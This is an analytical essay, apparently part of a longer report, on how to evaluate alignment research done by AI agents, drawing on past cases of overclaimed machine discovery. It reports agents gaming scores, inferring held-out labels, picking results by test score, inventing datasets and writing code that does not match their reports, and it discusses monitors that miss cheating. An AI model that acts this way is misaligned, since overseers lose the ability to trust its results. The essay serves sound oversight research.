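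Experiments may also save less human work than they seem to. In some plans, agents invent an alignment method and people accept it because it passes certain tests. An argument known as "automation collapse" holds that these tests mean little unless somebody can explain why a model that passes them is likely to be safe. That explanation has to cover the whole arrangement, including the agents, their freedom to search for a high score, and the reasons for trusting the tests despite that search. The automated plan therefore collapses into an alignment method that people designed, which needs as careful a justification as any other.

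Automation may still be useful. A method that agents find in two days may be much better than one that people would have found in a year, and a narrow claim about it may be simple to justify. For example, a good held-out test may be enough to show that a training method reduces one kind of false statement in one model, but a claim that the model will be honest in situations nobody has tested needs a much longer argument. If people can supply that argument, they should also ask whether it would support a simpler, less automated method, which would be easier to analyse.

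Alternatively, agents could also write the safety argument and design new kinds of experiment to support it. This would save the company's staff the work of writing the argument, but they would still have to decide whether it was right. That is a fuzzy, hard-to-supervise task, and it would involve judging unfamiliar reasoning about tests they did not design.

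## Does the historical record predict how automated alignment research will be judged?

People judge a new result partly by how similar claims have turned out before. Someone who knows the history of machine discovery might therefore mark down the claims of automated alignment research before reading a single paper. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Developers and commentators have often overstated what programs discovered.
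2. Much of the overstatement came from rediscovery, selection and self-grading.
3. All of these occur in automated alignment research.
4. Claims about such research therefore deserve a discount, meaning that readers should believe them less strongly than their authors do until somebody else has checked them.

The causes of past overclaiming are certainly present. The agents that Chen and colleagues built mostly adapted published methods, each headline score was the best of many, and Claude did much of the inspection of its own work. But these causes may do less damage now than they did in the 1970s, and the rest of the argument is also open to challenge.

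### Whether the famous cases are typical

The well-known cases are a biased sample. Critics wrote at length about AM and A-Lab because the claims were striking and doubtful, while programs that worked gave them little to write about. Nobody seems to have listed every claim of machine discovery since the 1960s and counted how many survived, so the word "often" in the argument isn't based on a measured rate.

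DENDRAL is the best early counterexample. Starting from a molecule's formula and its mass spectrum, the program worked out which groups of atoms the molecule must or must not contain. It then generated structures that met those conditions, predicted a spectrum for each and ranked the structures by how well their predicted spectra matched the measured one. The Stanford team later built a more general structure generator, CONGEN, and proved mathematically that it would list every structure a chemist's conditions allowed, without repeats. Chemists outside Stanford used it on their own problems over a computer network. Another offshoot, Meta-DENDRAL, searched for rules about how molecules break apart. As a test, it first recovered rules chemists already knew, and it then found new ones for three families of steroids. The team published the new rules in a leading chemistry journal in 1976.

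The verified mathematics of 2026 is also a reason to avoid general pessimism, because a computer checked OpenAI's proofs, and the company's interest in the outcome could not affect the check.

These successes make it hard to argue that discoveries are suspect simply because a machine made them. They are less reassuring about alignment research, because people could check both kinds of work against reliable evidence. DENDRAL's developers, for example, had spectra of molecules whose structures they already knew. A more defensible first premise would be that people have often overstated discoveries that nobody could check quickly. That would justify mild caution about benchmark scores, which others can reproduce, and serious caution about overall safety assessments.

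### Whether people do the same things

Human researchers also repeat one another's work without knowing it, publish their best results and judge their own experiments. If these habits justify trusting a fix less, a company choosing between an agent's fix and a researcher's should trust both less.

The two discounts need not be equal. The agents made far more attempts than the people, so luck contributed more to their best scores. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents running on the same model to share more of their errors than people do.

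Self-grading can lead to overclaiming, but it does not always. Lenat judged EURISKO's new rules himself every morning, and its fleets still beat strangers in two tournaments. Measuring how much self-grading matters would require comparing how often self-graded and independently graded claims fail.

### Whether the agents of 2026 resemble the old programs

Lenat wrote AM's concepts and rules by hand, so critics could suspect he had built in the answers. A language model learns from a huge range of text before anyone gives it a particular research problem, so its success is less likely to come from a builder tailoring it to that problem. It can also find things nobody asked it to look for.

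*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes agents working on a system that retrieves products from a catalogue. During an unrelated experiment, one agent noticed that the system's data on which products people buy together covered only about 17% of the items, and it proposed using the products' text to fill the gap. No person had set this as a goal. On held-out data, a full team of agents, including one that fixed code and one that criticised the work, raised the share of relevant products among the first six suggestions from 3.79% to 6.90%.

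People still contributed a good deal. The agent could see the gap only because its instructions included statistics about the data, and an agent that could change only the system's settings scored 3.73%, slightly below the version people had tuned. The figures also come from the system's own developers. It is also hard to rule out that a pretrained model has already read the answer, as the dispute over Claude's enzyme system showed.

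Developers are also more open than they used to be. Ritchie and Hanna had to reconstruct AM from Lenat's descriptions, but both teams of alignment researchers released their code. Wen and colleagues point out that scientists usually publish only what worked, while their agents record every negative result and dead end by default. With a complete record, outsiders could measure how selectively results were reported.

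Anyone judging automated alignment research would first have to read the record. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that the agents' logs in Arcadia Impact's experiments were full of jargon, and that researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. Publishing everything helps most when someone has the time to work through it, or tools that can do so reliably.

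### How large the discount should be

An example with invented numbers shows what we can and cannot learn from the history. Suppose researchers make 1,000 claims that a training method makes a model safer, and 300 of them are true. A developer's own evaluation reports success for 95% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. An independent test passes 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones.

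| Evidence for a claim | Real claims that pass | Other claims that pass | Chance that a passing claim is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The developer's own evaluation | 285 | 420 | 285/705, or about 40% |
| An independent test | 240 | 70 | 240/310, or about 77% |
| Both | 228 | 42 | 228/270, or about 84% |

The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is

chance of being real = (prior × pass rate if real) / (prior × pass rate if real + (1 − prior) × pass rate if not)

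where the prior is the chance before seeing the evidence, here 30%. The last row of the table assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes.

Passing the developer's evaluation adds only ten points because many ineffective methods also pass it. The independent test is harder for good methods to pass but much harder for bad ones, so passing it is stronger evidence that a method works. Readers can therefore discount self-graded results substantially without suspecting the developer of dishonesty.

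People will use the historical record to set their priors, and those priors will differ. A pass on the independent test raises a 10% prior to 47% and a 60% prior to 92%. A pass on a second independent test with the same error rates raises these probabilities to 88% and 99%, so the disagreement about history hardly matters any more.

The historical record is also easy to misuse in such a calculation because it consists mostly of claims whose developers had already announced a success. If 30% of those claims had held up, 30% would be the right estimate after an announcement. Raising it to 40% because of the announcement would count the announcement twice.

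Discounting the claims too heavily also does harm. In the example, a company that ignored all 1,000 claims would lose 300 real improvements. If it accepted everything that passed the developers' own evaluations, it would lose only 15 but adopt 420 methods that did not work. If it required the independent test instead, it would lose 60 real improvements and adopt 70 methods that did not work. Alignment researchers are scarce, so they may have no substitute ready for a sound method they reject. For instance, the agents' fix for prompt injection did very well in the audit, and a company that dismissed it because AM had disappointed people would leave its users exposed for a poor reason.

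A false claim that a whole model is safe could do far more harm than a useless training method. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes in automating safety work might leave little margin for error if the approach then suddenly fails. A good record on easy tasks should raise our confidence in automated work on similar tasks, but it is weaker evidence about harder ones.

### Four predictions about reception

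The old cases also suggest how people will receive automated alignment research. We can compare this with how people received the two papers on automated alignment researchers.

| Prediction | Earlier case | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The headline figure outlives its caveats | AM's "hundreds" of rediscovered concepts, of which Lenat thought about two dozen significant | Coverage that gives the caveats equal prominence |
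| Outsiders find the main flaws | A-Lab's misidentified compounds | Authors who disclose the flaws first |
| Authors narrow a claim instead of withdrawing it | A-Lab's materials, later described as new to its prediction platform | A withdrawal, or a claim that needs no change |
| People dispute the credit | The enzyme system | No rival discoverer and no argument over the machine's share |

This is a weak test because anyone who derives the predictions now can already see how the papers fared. The two papers are also barely independent, since both came from Anthropic's fellows programme and share two authors, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner.

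### Headline figures and their caveats

The April paper's summary reports a score of 0.97 for the agents and 0.23 for people, and concludes that automating this kind of research is "already practical". It mentions that the agents gamed the scoring in unexpected ways but omits the unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4. It also describes the scores as results on a "held-out test set". Wen and colleagues concede only much further down that this had become a validation set, which is the most important statistical weakness of the 0.97.

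Anthropic's announcement was more balanced than the summary. Anthropic gave the production trial its own paragraph and warned that human oversight "remains essential".

Press coverage was divided. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Claude could do alignment research at roughly four times the effectiveness of people. The "four" is evidently 0.97 divided by 0.23, a ratio of two scores on one task, which is weak evidence of effectiveness at alignment research in general. The Decoder's headline about the production trial was overly pessimistic. Its article also covered the weaker result on code and the agents' attempts to game the scoring.

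The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, falls between them. It included the 97% and the reward hacking, and classed the experiment as a hazard because of the hacking, but it left out the production trial. The reward hacking may have been included because a story about cheating agents is easy to retell. Neither this entry nor The Decoder's article included the duller point about the validation set.

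Among specialists, the caveats have lasted fairly well. Clark (2026) put the topic first in the title of *Import AI 454* without a figure, though he co-founded Anthropic and so is not an outside judge. Four months after the April paper, Chen and colleagues cited it partly to support the statement that such agents are prone to cheating. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) has a less helpful technical description. It explains that the correct labels never entered the agents' workspace, which is how Wen and colleagues designed the system, but the agents had inferred some of the labels from their scores.

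Anthropic's announcement of the August paper charted the agents' best methods on deception against the average human idea, 85% to 20%. A chart in the paper appears to put the best human idea at 68%, against 82% for the agents. The agents' score is about 20% higher in relative terms, which matches the advantage given in the announcement's text, so a careful reader can find the narrower lead. Someone who remembers only the announcement's chart will think the lead was much larger.

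The prediction therefore holds for only some readers. Some accounts dropped the caveats, but anyone who relied on The Decoder's April story would have made the opposite error.

### Who found the flaws

The historical record has been a poor guide here. Both papers disclosed their own most serious known weaknesses, from the label-guessing in the April paper to the upward bias of the best scores in the August paper. Lenat had been frank too, but Ritchie and Hanna still had to find the inconsistencies in his account of AM.

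Chen and colleagues did get outside feedback before publication. In both versions of the August paper, they thank Aleksandr Bowkis, who led the paper on undetected errors, for his feedback. His comments are not public, but a team that consults a prominent critic in advance leaves him fewer problems to expose later.

Since then, experts have mostly discussed how far such results extend. Kirgis and colleagues, who cite the April paper, tested other agents on open-ended questions and found that the agents did badly. Their finding limits what anyone can infer from the April result, but it doesn't identify an error in that result.

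It may also be too early to say that the prediction has failed, since the main critique of AM appeared eight years after Lenat's thesis. Authors can disclose only the flaws they know about, and the hardest flaw to notice is a mistaken idea of what needs measuring. A commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues compares this with aircraft automation in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers had verified that autopilots met their specifications, yet some aircraft flew into the ground with the autopilot working as specified. According to the commenter, it took researchers from another field, human factors, to recognise that pilots could lose track of what the automation was doing. If the alignment benchmarks have such a flaw, people who did not choose them may be the first to see it.

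### From "reliably" to "well-characterized"

On 28 August 2026, Chen and colleagues published their second study as "Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures". Within days they posted a version on arXiv titled "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures". The change removes the claim that the agents succeed reliably and limits the remaining claim to well-characterized failures.

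The authors changed other phrases at the same time:

| Subject | First version | arXiv version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on general capability | "preserving" | "largely preserving" |
| What people submitted | "methods" | "one-shot methods" |
| What decides whether a fix works | "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" | "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" |
| The agents' debt to an earlier sycophancy paper | "following" it | "building on" its use of synthetic data |

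All but the last of these changes make the claim more modest. "Largely" allows for the trained models' loss of some ability, and "one-shot" makes it clear in the abstract that people had no chance to improve their ideas. The main results stayed the same. This episode fits well with the prediction that authors narrow a claim without withdrawing it.

The word "reliably" in the old title had some basis. The agents improved the benchmark scores for all ten failures, and 30 further runs on seven of them also did well without a researcher's idea to start from. But on sycophancy even the best method closed only 26% of the gap, and readers could easily take the old title to cover failures that nobody has yet described. Chen and colleagues also kept the word in several places. In the introduction to the arXiv version, they still ask whether agents can "reliably mitigate common alignment failures",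 and they write later that the agents reliably mitigated all ten failures together on larger models. In the abstract, they still suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, which goes beyond what the experiment tested.

Chen and colleagues do not say in the paper's main text why they changed the title. Outside criticism is one possible reason, but there are also signs of ordinary editing. For example, they replaced a 2004 working paper in the references with the journal article it became. They had also apparently begun softening at least one phrase before outsiders had much time to object. In a copy of the blog version from 28 August, they had already written "largely preserving" in the summary, but a figure caption just below it still had "preserving".

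Chen and colleagues deserve credit for this revision, which took them days. A-Lab's team took more than two years to correct its paper. But the blog and the company's announcement, which probably has the widest readership, kept the old title. In a copy from 23 November, Anthropic still stated that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", nearly three months after the authors had qualified that claim.

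### Who gets the credit

Nobody appears to have claimed that either team's agents took an unpublished idea, so there has been no equivalent of the enzyme dispute. People could disagree about how much credit the agents deserve for the April result, but the experiment provides evidence they can use.

Anthropic reports that agents without suggested starting directions scored "almost triple the human baseline", or a little under 0.69, compared with 0.97 for the team that had them. If that comparison is representative, a few vague suggestions added nearly 0.3 to the score. Lenat could only estimate his share of EURISKO's victory, whereas this difference was measured, though with only one team under each condition.

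Other details favour the agents. Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. They call one method "alien". It compares the weak teacher's labels with how the stronger model internally groups the examples, then trains only on the half whose labels seem to fit best. This method scored 0.75, more than three times the human result.

Dietterich asked whether brute force would have done nearly as well as AM's rules, and the same question applies to the agents. Anthropic allows that the volume of cheap experiments may make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. Wen and colleagues partly answered the question during development, when they found that the agents' own judgement was a better guide than an evolutionary search that keeps or drops ideas according to their scores. Such a search might abandon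 a whole approach because one training run had become unstable, while an agent could read the training log, find the fault and try again. They had not confirmed this finding at full scale. A controlled comparison of the two methods would show how much of the 0.97 came from the agents' reasoning and how much from the number of attempts.

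## Evaluation practices the record recommends

Most remedies for overclaiming are old practices that careful scientists already follow, such as writing down methods in advance, keeping test data separate and counting failures. Seven such practices are well suited to the failures of machine discovery, although several would have caught less than one might expect. All seven are weaker for judging whether a model is safe than for judging whether a training method works.

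### Describe the method before seeing the results

A-Lab's team sometimes replaced a predicted structure after it fitted the measurements badly. If they had written beforehand that Mg₃NiO₄ must show an extra peak at about 21 degrees, they would have had to record a failure. Requiring such predictions in advance would have caught the eight products whose fitted structure was not the predicted one. It would have missed the three that were already in the standard database, which only a literature search could reveal.

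Chen and colleagues built the practice into their system. Before training a model, each agent wrote a short paper that described its method's objective, data and settings and explained why it expected the method to succeed, but included no results. The system stored this text under a permanent identifier and attached it unchanged to the score. A monitor's approval covered only the exact code it had read, so an agent that edited its code had to apply again. The evaluator did not score unapproved code.

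These frozen descriptions take little effort and stop an agent from changing its explanation to suit the score. However, they did not have to include a predicted score, so hardly any result could contradict them. The agents also wrote about 150 of them for each failure, and the winner's description looks like a confirmed prediction only if the others are ignored. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of removing the agents' shared forum, the literature survey and internet access, but report no such test for the frozen descriptions, so we don't know how much freezing them helped.

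A stricter version would make researchers state in advance which result would count against their claim. This works for a training method, which has clearly failed if the audit shows no improvement, but it works badly for the claim that a model is not scheming, because a scheming model that recognised the tests would pass them too.

### Keep a final test and score it once

In the weak-to-strong experiment, a second set of chat questions, scored once after the agents had finished, would have exposed lucky seeds and leaked labels. It would not have predicted the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4, because testing the same small models on new questions cannot show what happens in a large one.

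Hiding the test answers from a system isn't enough if it can still see the test scores. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) showed this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, using Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, two programs that carry out and write up machine-learning research. They took sets of five experiments that ranked the same on the training, validation and test data, then reversed the order of the test scores and left the others alone. A program that chose properly, by validation score, would have kept its choice. AI Scientist-v2 picked the experiment with the best validation score in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% afterwards. It had never picked the experiment with the worst validation score before the reversal, but did so in 49% of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but by less.

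Part of this check takes little compute. Training the 150 methods in the study of ten alignment failures took about 75 hours on a graphics processor, at half an hour per run. Retraining the five leading methods from three new seeds each would add 7.5 hours. New questions take more work, because someone has to collect and inspect them and each set is good for only one final test.

If a model fails its final audit before release, the developer should repair it and audit it again, but the first audit then becomes part of the development process. The developer could keep several audits sealed and report how many it has opened. Even so, a sealed audit can share a flaw with the earlier ones, as the shortcuts in the mathematics data showed.

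### Report every attempt

A full count of attempts would have shown how often to expect successes like EURISKO's tournament wins or Astra's ten proofs, though it would not have overturned them. The count is more important when results are noisy scores, because readers can use it to estimate how much luck has raised the best score.

Software can record agents' attempts automatically, so most of the work is in reading the record. What to count is less obvious. Wen and colleagues let their agents train models and run preliminary experiments at any time, so the number of submissions understates the number of tries. Counting every training run would overstate it, since some runs only test whether the code works. Researchers can report both numbers.

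If a company runs 40 audits and describes only the 30 reassuring ones, its safety assessment can be misleading even if each description is accurate. Listing every audit before it starts would prevent this. But an executive would still not know from the list how many of the audits rest on the same assumption, and therefore how much independent evidence they provide.

### Use graders with no stake in the answer

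The chemists who corrected A-Lab's claims had no stake in its success and knew enough about disordered crystals to see what the team had missed. Graders with both qualities would probably have caught most of A-Lab's errors before publication, and they might have stopped Anthropic from counting a missing survey answer as a "no". But such people are scarce, so developers can use them only for the most important results.

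AI models will have to grade the rest, but developers can at least choose graders from a different company than the models being graded. In the study of ten failures, Claude models inspected and audited the work of Claude agents. Having another company's model judge the saved audits would cost far less than repeating the experiment.

How much this would help depends on whether the two families make the same mistakes. If each of two monitors misses 40% of the cheating and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 16%. If they overlook exactly the same cases, the second monitor adds nothing. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the monitors' mistakes probably overlap in part. Luo and colleagues used a Google model to look for faults in research whose code came partly from an OpenAI model, but they did not compare it with a grader from the same family. A developer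 could make that comparison by planting cheats in a sample of records and counting how many each monitor misses.

An independent grader has less reason to want a particular answer, but still needs some way of knowing the right one. For example, an outsider may have to guess, just as the developer does, whether a probe of a small model reveals anything about a large one.

### Release the code and the full logs

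With AM's code and a record of its runs, Ritchie and Hanna could have seen when the program applied each rule, and others could have tested whether a brute-force search performed equally well. Two recent studies measure how much access to code and run records helps when AI agents do the research.

Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 for four faults, using a task they had designed so that no model could have read about it. The task consisted of sequences of coloured shapes and a hidden rule for accepting them, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

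| Possible fault | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | The program chose four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty | Agent Laboratory usually took the first four listed. AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers when it saw earlier best scores, and 18% when it did not |
| Training on test data | Wrong labels limited the score an honest method could expect to about 80% or 70% | No sign of the fault, but both programs sometimes used smaller or invented datasets |
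| Reporting only the more flattering measure | Two equally valid measures gave different scores | No sign of the fault, but the choice could depend on which measure came first in the instructions |
| Choosing results by test score | The researchers reversed the test scores | Both programs had the fault |

The invented and reduced datasets could seriously mislead a reader. In four of its 20 runs, AI Scientist-v2 reported test scores between 97% and 100%. The researchers noticed because these scores were well above the limit they had set. An ordinary reader would have had no such warning, and the finished papers sometimes did not mention the change of data.

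Luo and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to look for the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They ran the model on each project twice, once with the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
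| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did about as well as chance at detecting faults. Adding the logs and code improved accuracy for every fault, most of all for training on test data, where it rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. That fault had not occurred naturally, so the researchers planted it by editing the code and changing the logs to match. A real mistake might be easier or harder to find.

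The 74% would also be less useful where faults are rarer. Among 1,000 projects of which 100 are faulty, a grader with these error rates would flag about 78 faulty projects and 270 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. It could help people decide which projects to examine first, but it could not safely replace human review.

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents release in practice, using 188 projects from AutoSOTA, a system of agents that tries to improve on the best published AI models. Each project should have contained a report, code and results, but 92 of them, nearly half, lacked something essential, usually the data or a trained model. The paper classified these projects as unverifiable and did not count them as wrong.

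They checked the other 96 by hand, using AI models to flag possible problems. In 28, the code did not support what the report claimed. The most common problem, in ten projects, was code that did something substantially different from the method described. In seven, test data or labels had leaked into the development of the method. One report credited an improvement to a technique that the code did not use.

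Rerunning the code would not have revealed all of these mismatches. The researchers could reproduce the reported numbers in 33 of the 96 projects, but in eight of those 33, the agent's code did not match the method in its report. A developer's engineers may then apply the reported method, which nobody has tested, to a much larger model.

Shen and colleagues also built an automated auditor, ReAgent, which lists a report's claims, looks for the code behind each one and then runs the experiments. Their accuracy figures imply that its reading of the code caught 23 of the 28 faulty projects and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. A version of Luo and colleagues' method caught all 28 but also flagged 66 of the sound ones, which makes it almost useless here, though it was designed to find other faults. All the projects came from one system, and the study did not compare them with human research,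 so it does not show that agents' code is less faithful than people's.

These checks have a more basic limit in alignment research, because code can match a report perfectly even when the benchmark fails to measure deception. Luo and colleagues warn that an auditor may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs. Companies also won't publish everything they use to train a commercial model. Outside auditors can inspect this material under a confidentiality agreement, as METR did with Anthropic's unpublished evidence, but other researchers then have to trust the auditors.

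### Give people equal time and equal tries

Giving people and agents equal conditions in the two experiments would have shown how much of the agents' lead came from good ideas and how much from having more chances. It would not have changed whether the agents' methods worked.

Giving human researchers as many hours as the agents is expensive. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, matching the 800 hours of the weak-to-strong agents would cost $120,000, compared with about $18,000 for the agents. Matching five agents for 48 hours would cost $36,000 per alignment failure, or about $250,000 for the seven on which people competed.

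An easier option is to remove the agents' extra tries by comparing the human proposals with each agent's first method, written before it had received any scores. Chen and colleagues' records should already contain most of the data needed. This comparison wouldn't measure how well people would do with feedback, but it would be a fairer test of who had the better initial ideas.

Human baselines are harder to interpret when no score can settle the comparison. Judges would have to read both sides' work without knowing who wrote it, and they might prefer the more polished report. The comparison may not matter for a release decision, because a company needs to know whether the evidence for its model is good enough, and an agent that outperforms two researchers could still produce inadequate evidence.

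### Word the claim no wider than the test

More accurate wording would have prevented the overclaims in Lenat's abstract and Weil's post about GPT-5 without any new experiments, so this practice requires the least work of the seven.

The 0.97 result is a good one to practise on. Wen and colleagues write in their summary that their agents "outperform human researchers, suggesting that automating this kind of research is already practical", but the tests support a narrower claim.

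| Words in the claim | What the tests covered |
|---|---|
| "outperform" | A score of 0.97 against 0.23, on a test that the agents could use without limit |
| "human researchers" | Two of the authors, who spent seven days tuning four published methods |
| "this kind of research" | One task with one pair of small models, plus trials of two methods on mathematics and code |
| "already practical" | A single trial on a production model, which showed no clear gain |

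A version that stays within the tests might read:

Nine Claude agents started from directions that people had suggested and looked for ways to train a small language model on labels from an even smaller one. They could score their methods on a chat test as many times as they wanted, and their best method recovered 0.97 of the performance gap on that test. Two researchers who spent a week tuning four published methods reached 0.23. With new settings, the agents' best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. A second method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. In the only trial on a production model, one of the agents' leading methods gave no measurable improvement.

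This version still describes an impressive result. It omits the word "practical" because that is a judgement about future work. Wen and colleagues can reasonably argue for that judgement, but readers should be able to tell the argument from the result. This version is too long for a headline, which could instead say "AI agents find a strong training method in a small-model test".

An executive who reads a narrowly worded claim, such as a given drop in false statements on two benchmarks, still has to decide whether the model is honest enough to release. That decision requires a wider inference, and careful wording only ensures that the executive makes it openly.

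### Whether the checks take too long

Capabilities keep advancing while checks are carried out. A company that waits for outside experts to review a better fix may release a model with its old safeguards, and its competitors may not wait at all. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to have trouble keeping pace even without extra checks. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each was quick to train. Harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, and each test of a fix could take as long. Capabilities researchers get feedback more easily, so alignment could fall further behind.

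This objection has some force against expert review and fully equal human baselines, but little against frozen descriptions, automatic logs and careful wording, which take almost no time. The checks can also save time, since a team that builds on a false result may lose weeks. Agents read one another's findings, so they can spread an error through a whole project before anybody notices.

A developer can also adopt a fix without treating it as evidence of safety. If an agent's method seems to make a model less vulnerable to prompt injection, and tests find no serious side effects, the developer can use it while slower checks continue. If the method turns out not to work, users are roughly where they were before. The danger comes when the developer also cites the method as a reason to release a more powerful model or remove another safeguard before those checks are finished.

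Waiting matters most when a mistake would be hard to undo. Bowkis and colleagues note that science corrects itself well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well where they are not, as in psychology. Fast research helps little if nobody can tell before a release which of its conclusions are right. This argument assumes that companies are willing to delay a release, since a company that won't gains little from knowing that its evidence is weak.

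### Matching the checks to the decision

The amount of checking should therefore depend on what someone plans to do with a result. An idea for an experiment needs very little checking, because the experiment will test it. A claim that a whole model is safe needs much more, including an explanation of why good test results should predict good behaviour in use.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss several techniques that might help with that explanation. Assessors could draw a network showing which findings depend on the same assumptions, as some safety engineers do. Experts could judge the evidence separately, see one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people have time to examine, though Bowkis and colleagues present this as an idea for future research. They do not expect better human review to be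 enough on its own.

The following scale applies the seven practices to four uses of an agent's work. Each use also requires the checks in the rows above it.

| Use of the result | Checks it needs | Likely cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| An idea worth trying | A clear description, and code that someone or a monitor has inspected | A wasted experiment |
| A measured fix for a known fault in a test model | A description frozen before scoring, a count of all attempts, new training seeds, a final test scored once, and a check for lost abilities | Other researchers build on a false result |
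| A fix that a company relies on in a released model | A trial on that model, an audit by an unrelated AI model and by people outside the team, and monitoring after release with a way to reverse the change | Users remain exposed to the fault, or the model becomes less useful |
| Evidence for deploying a new model | Outside assessors with access to code and logs, a list of every audit including the failures, tests of the auditors on planted flaws, a written argument from the tests to behaviour in use that states shared assumptions, and safeguards that would still work if the argument were wrong | Serious harm that nobody can undo |
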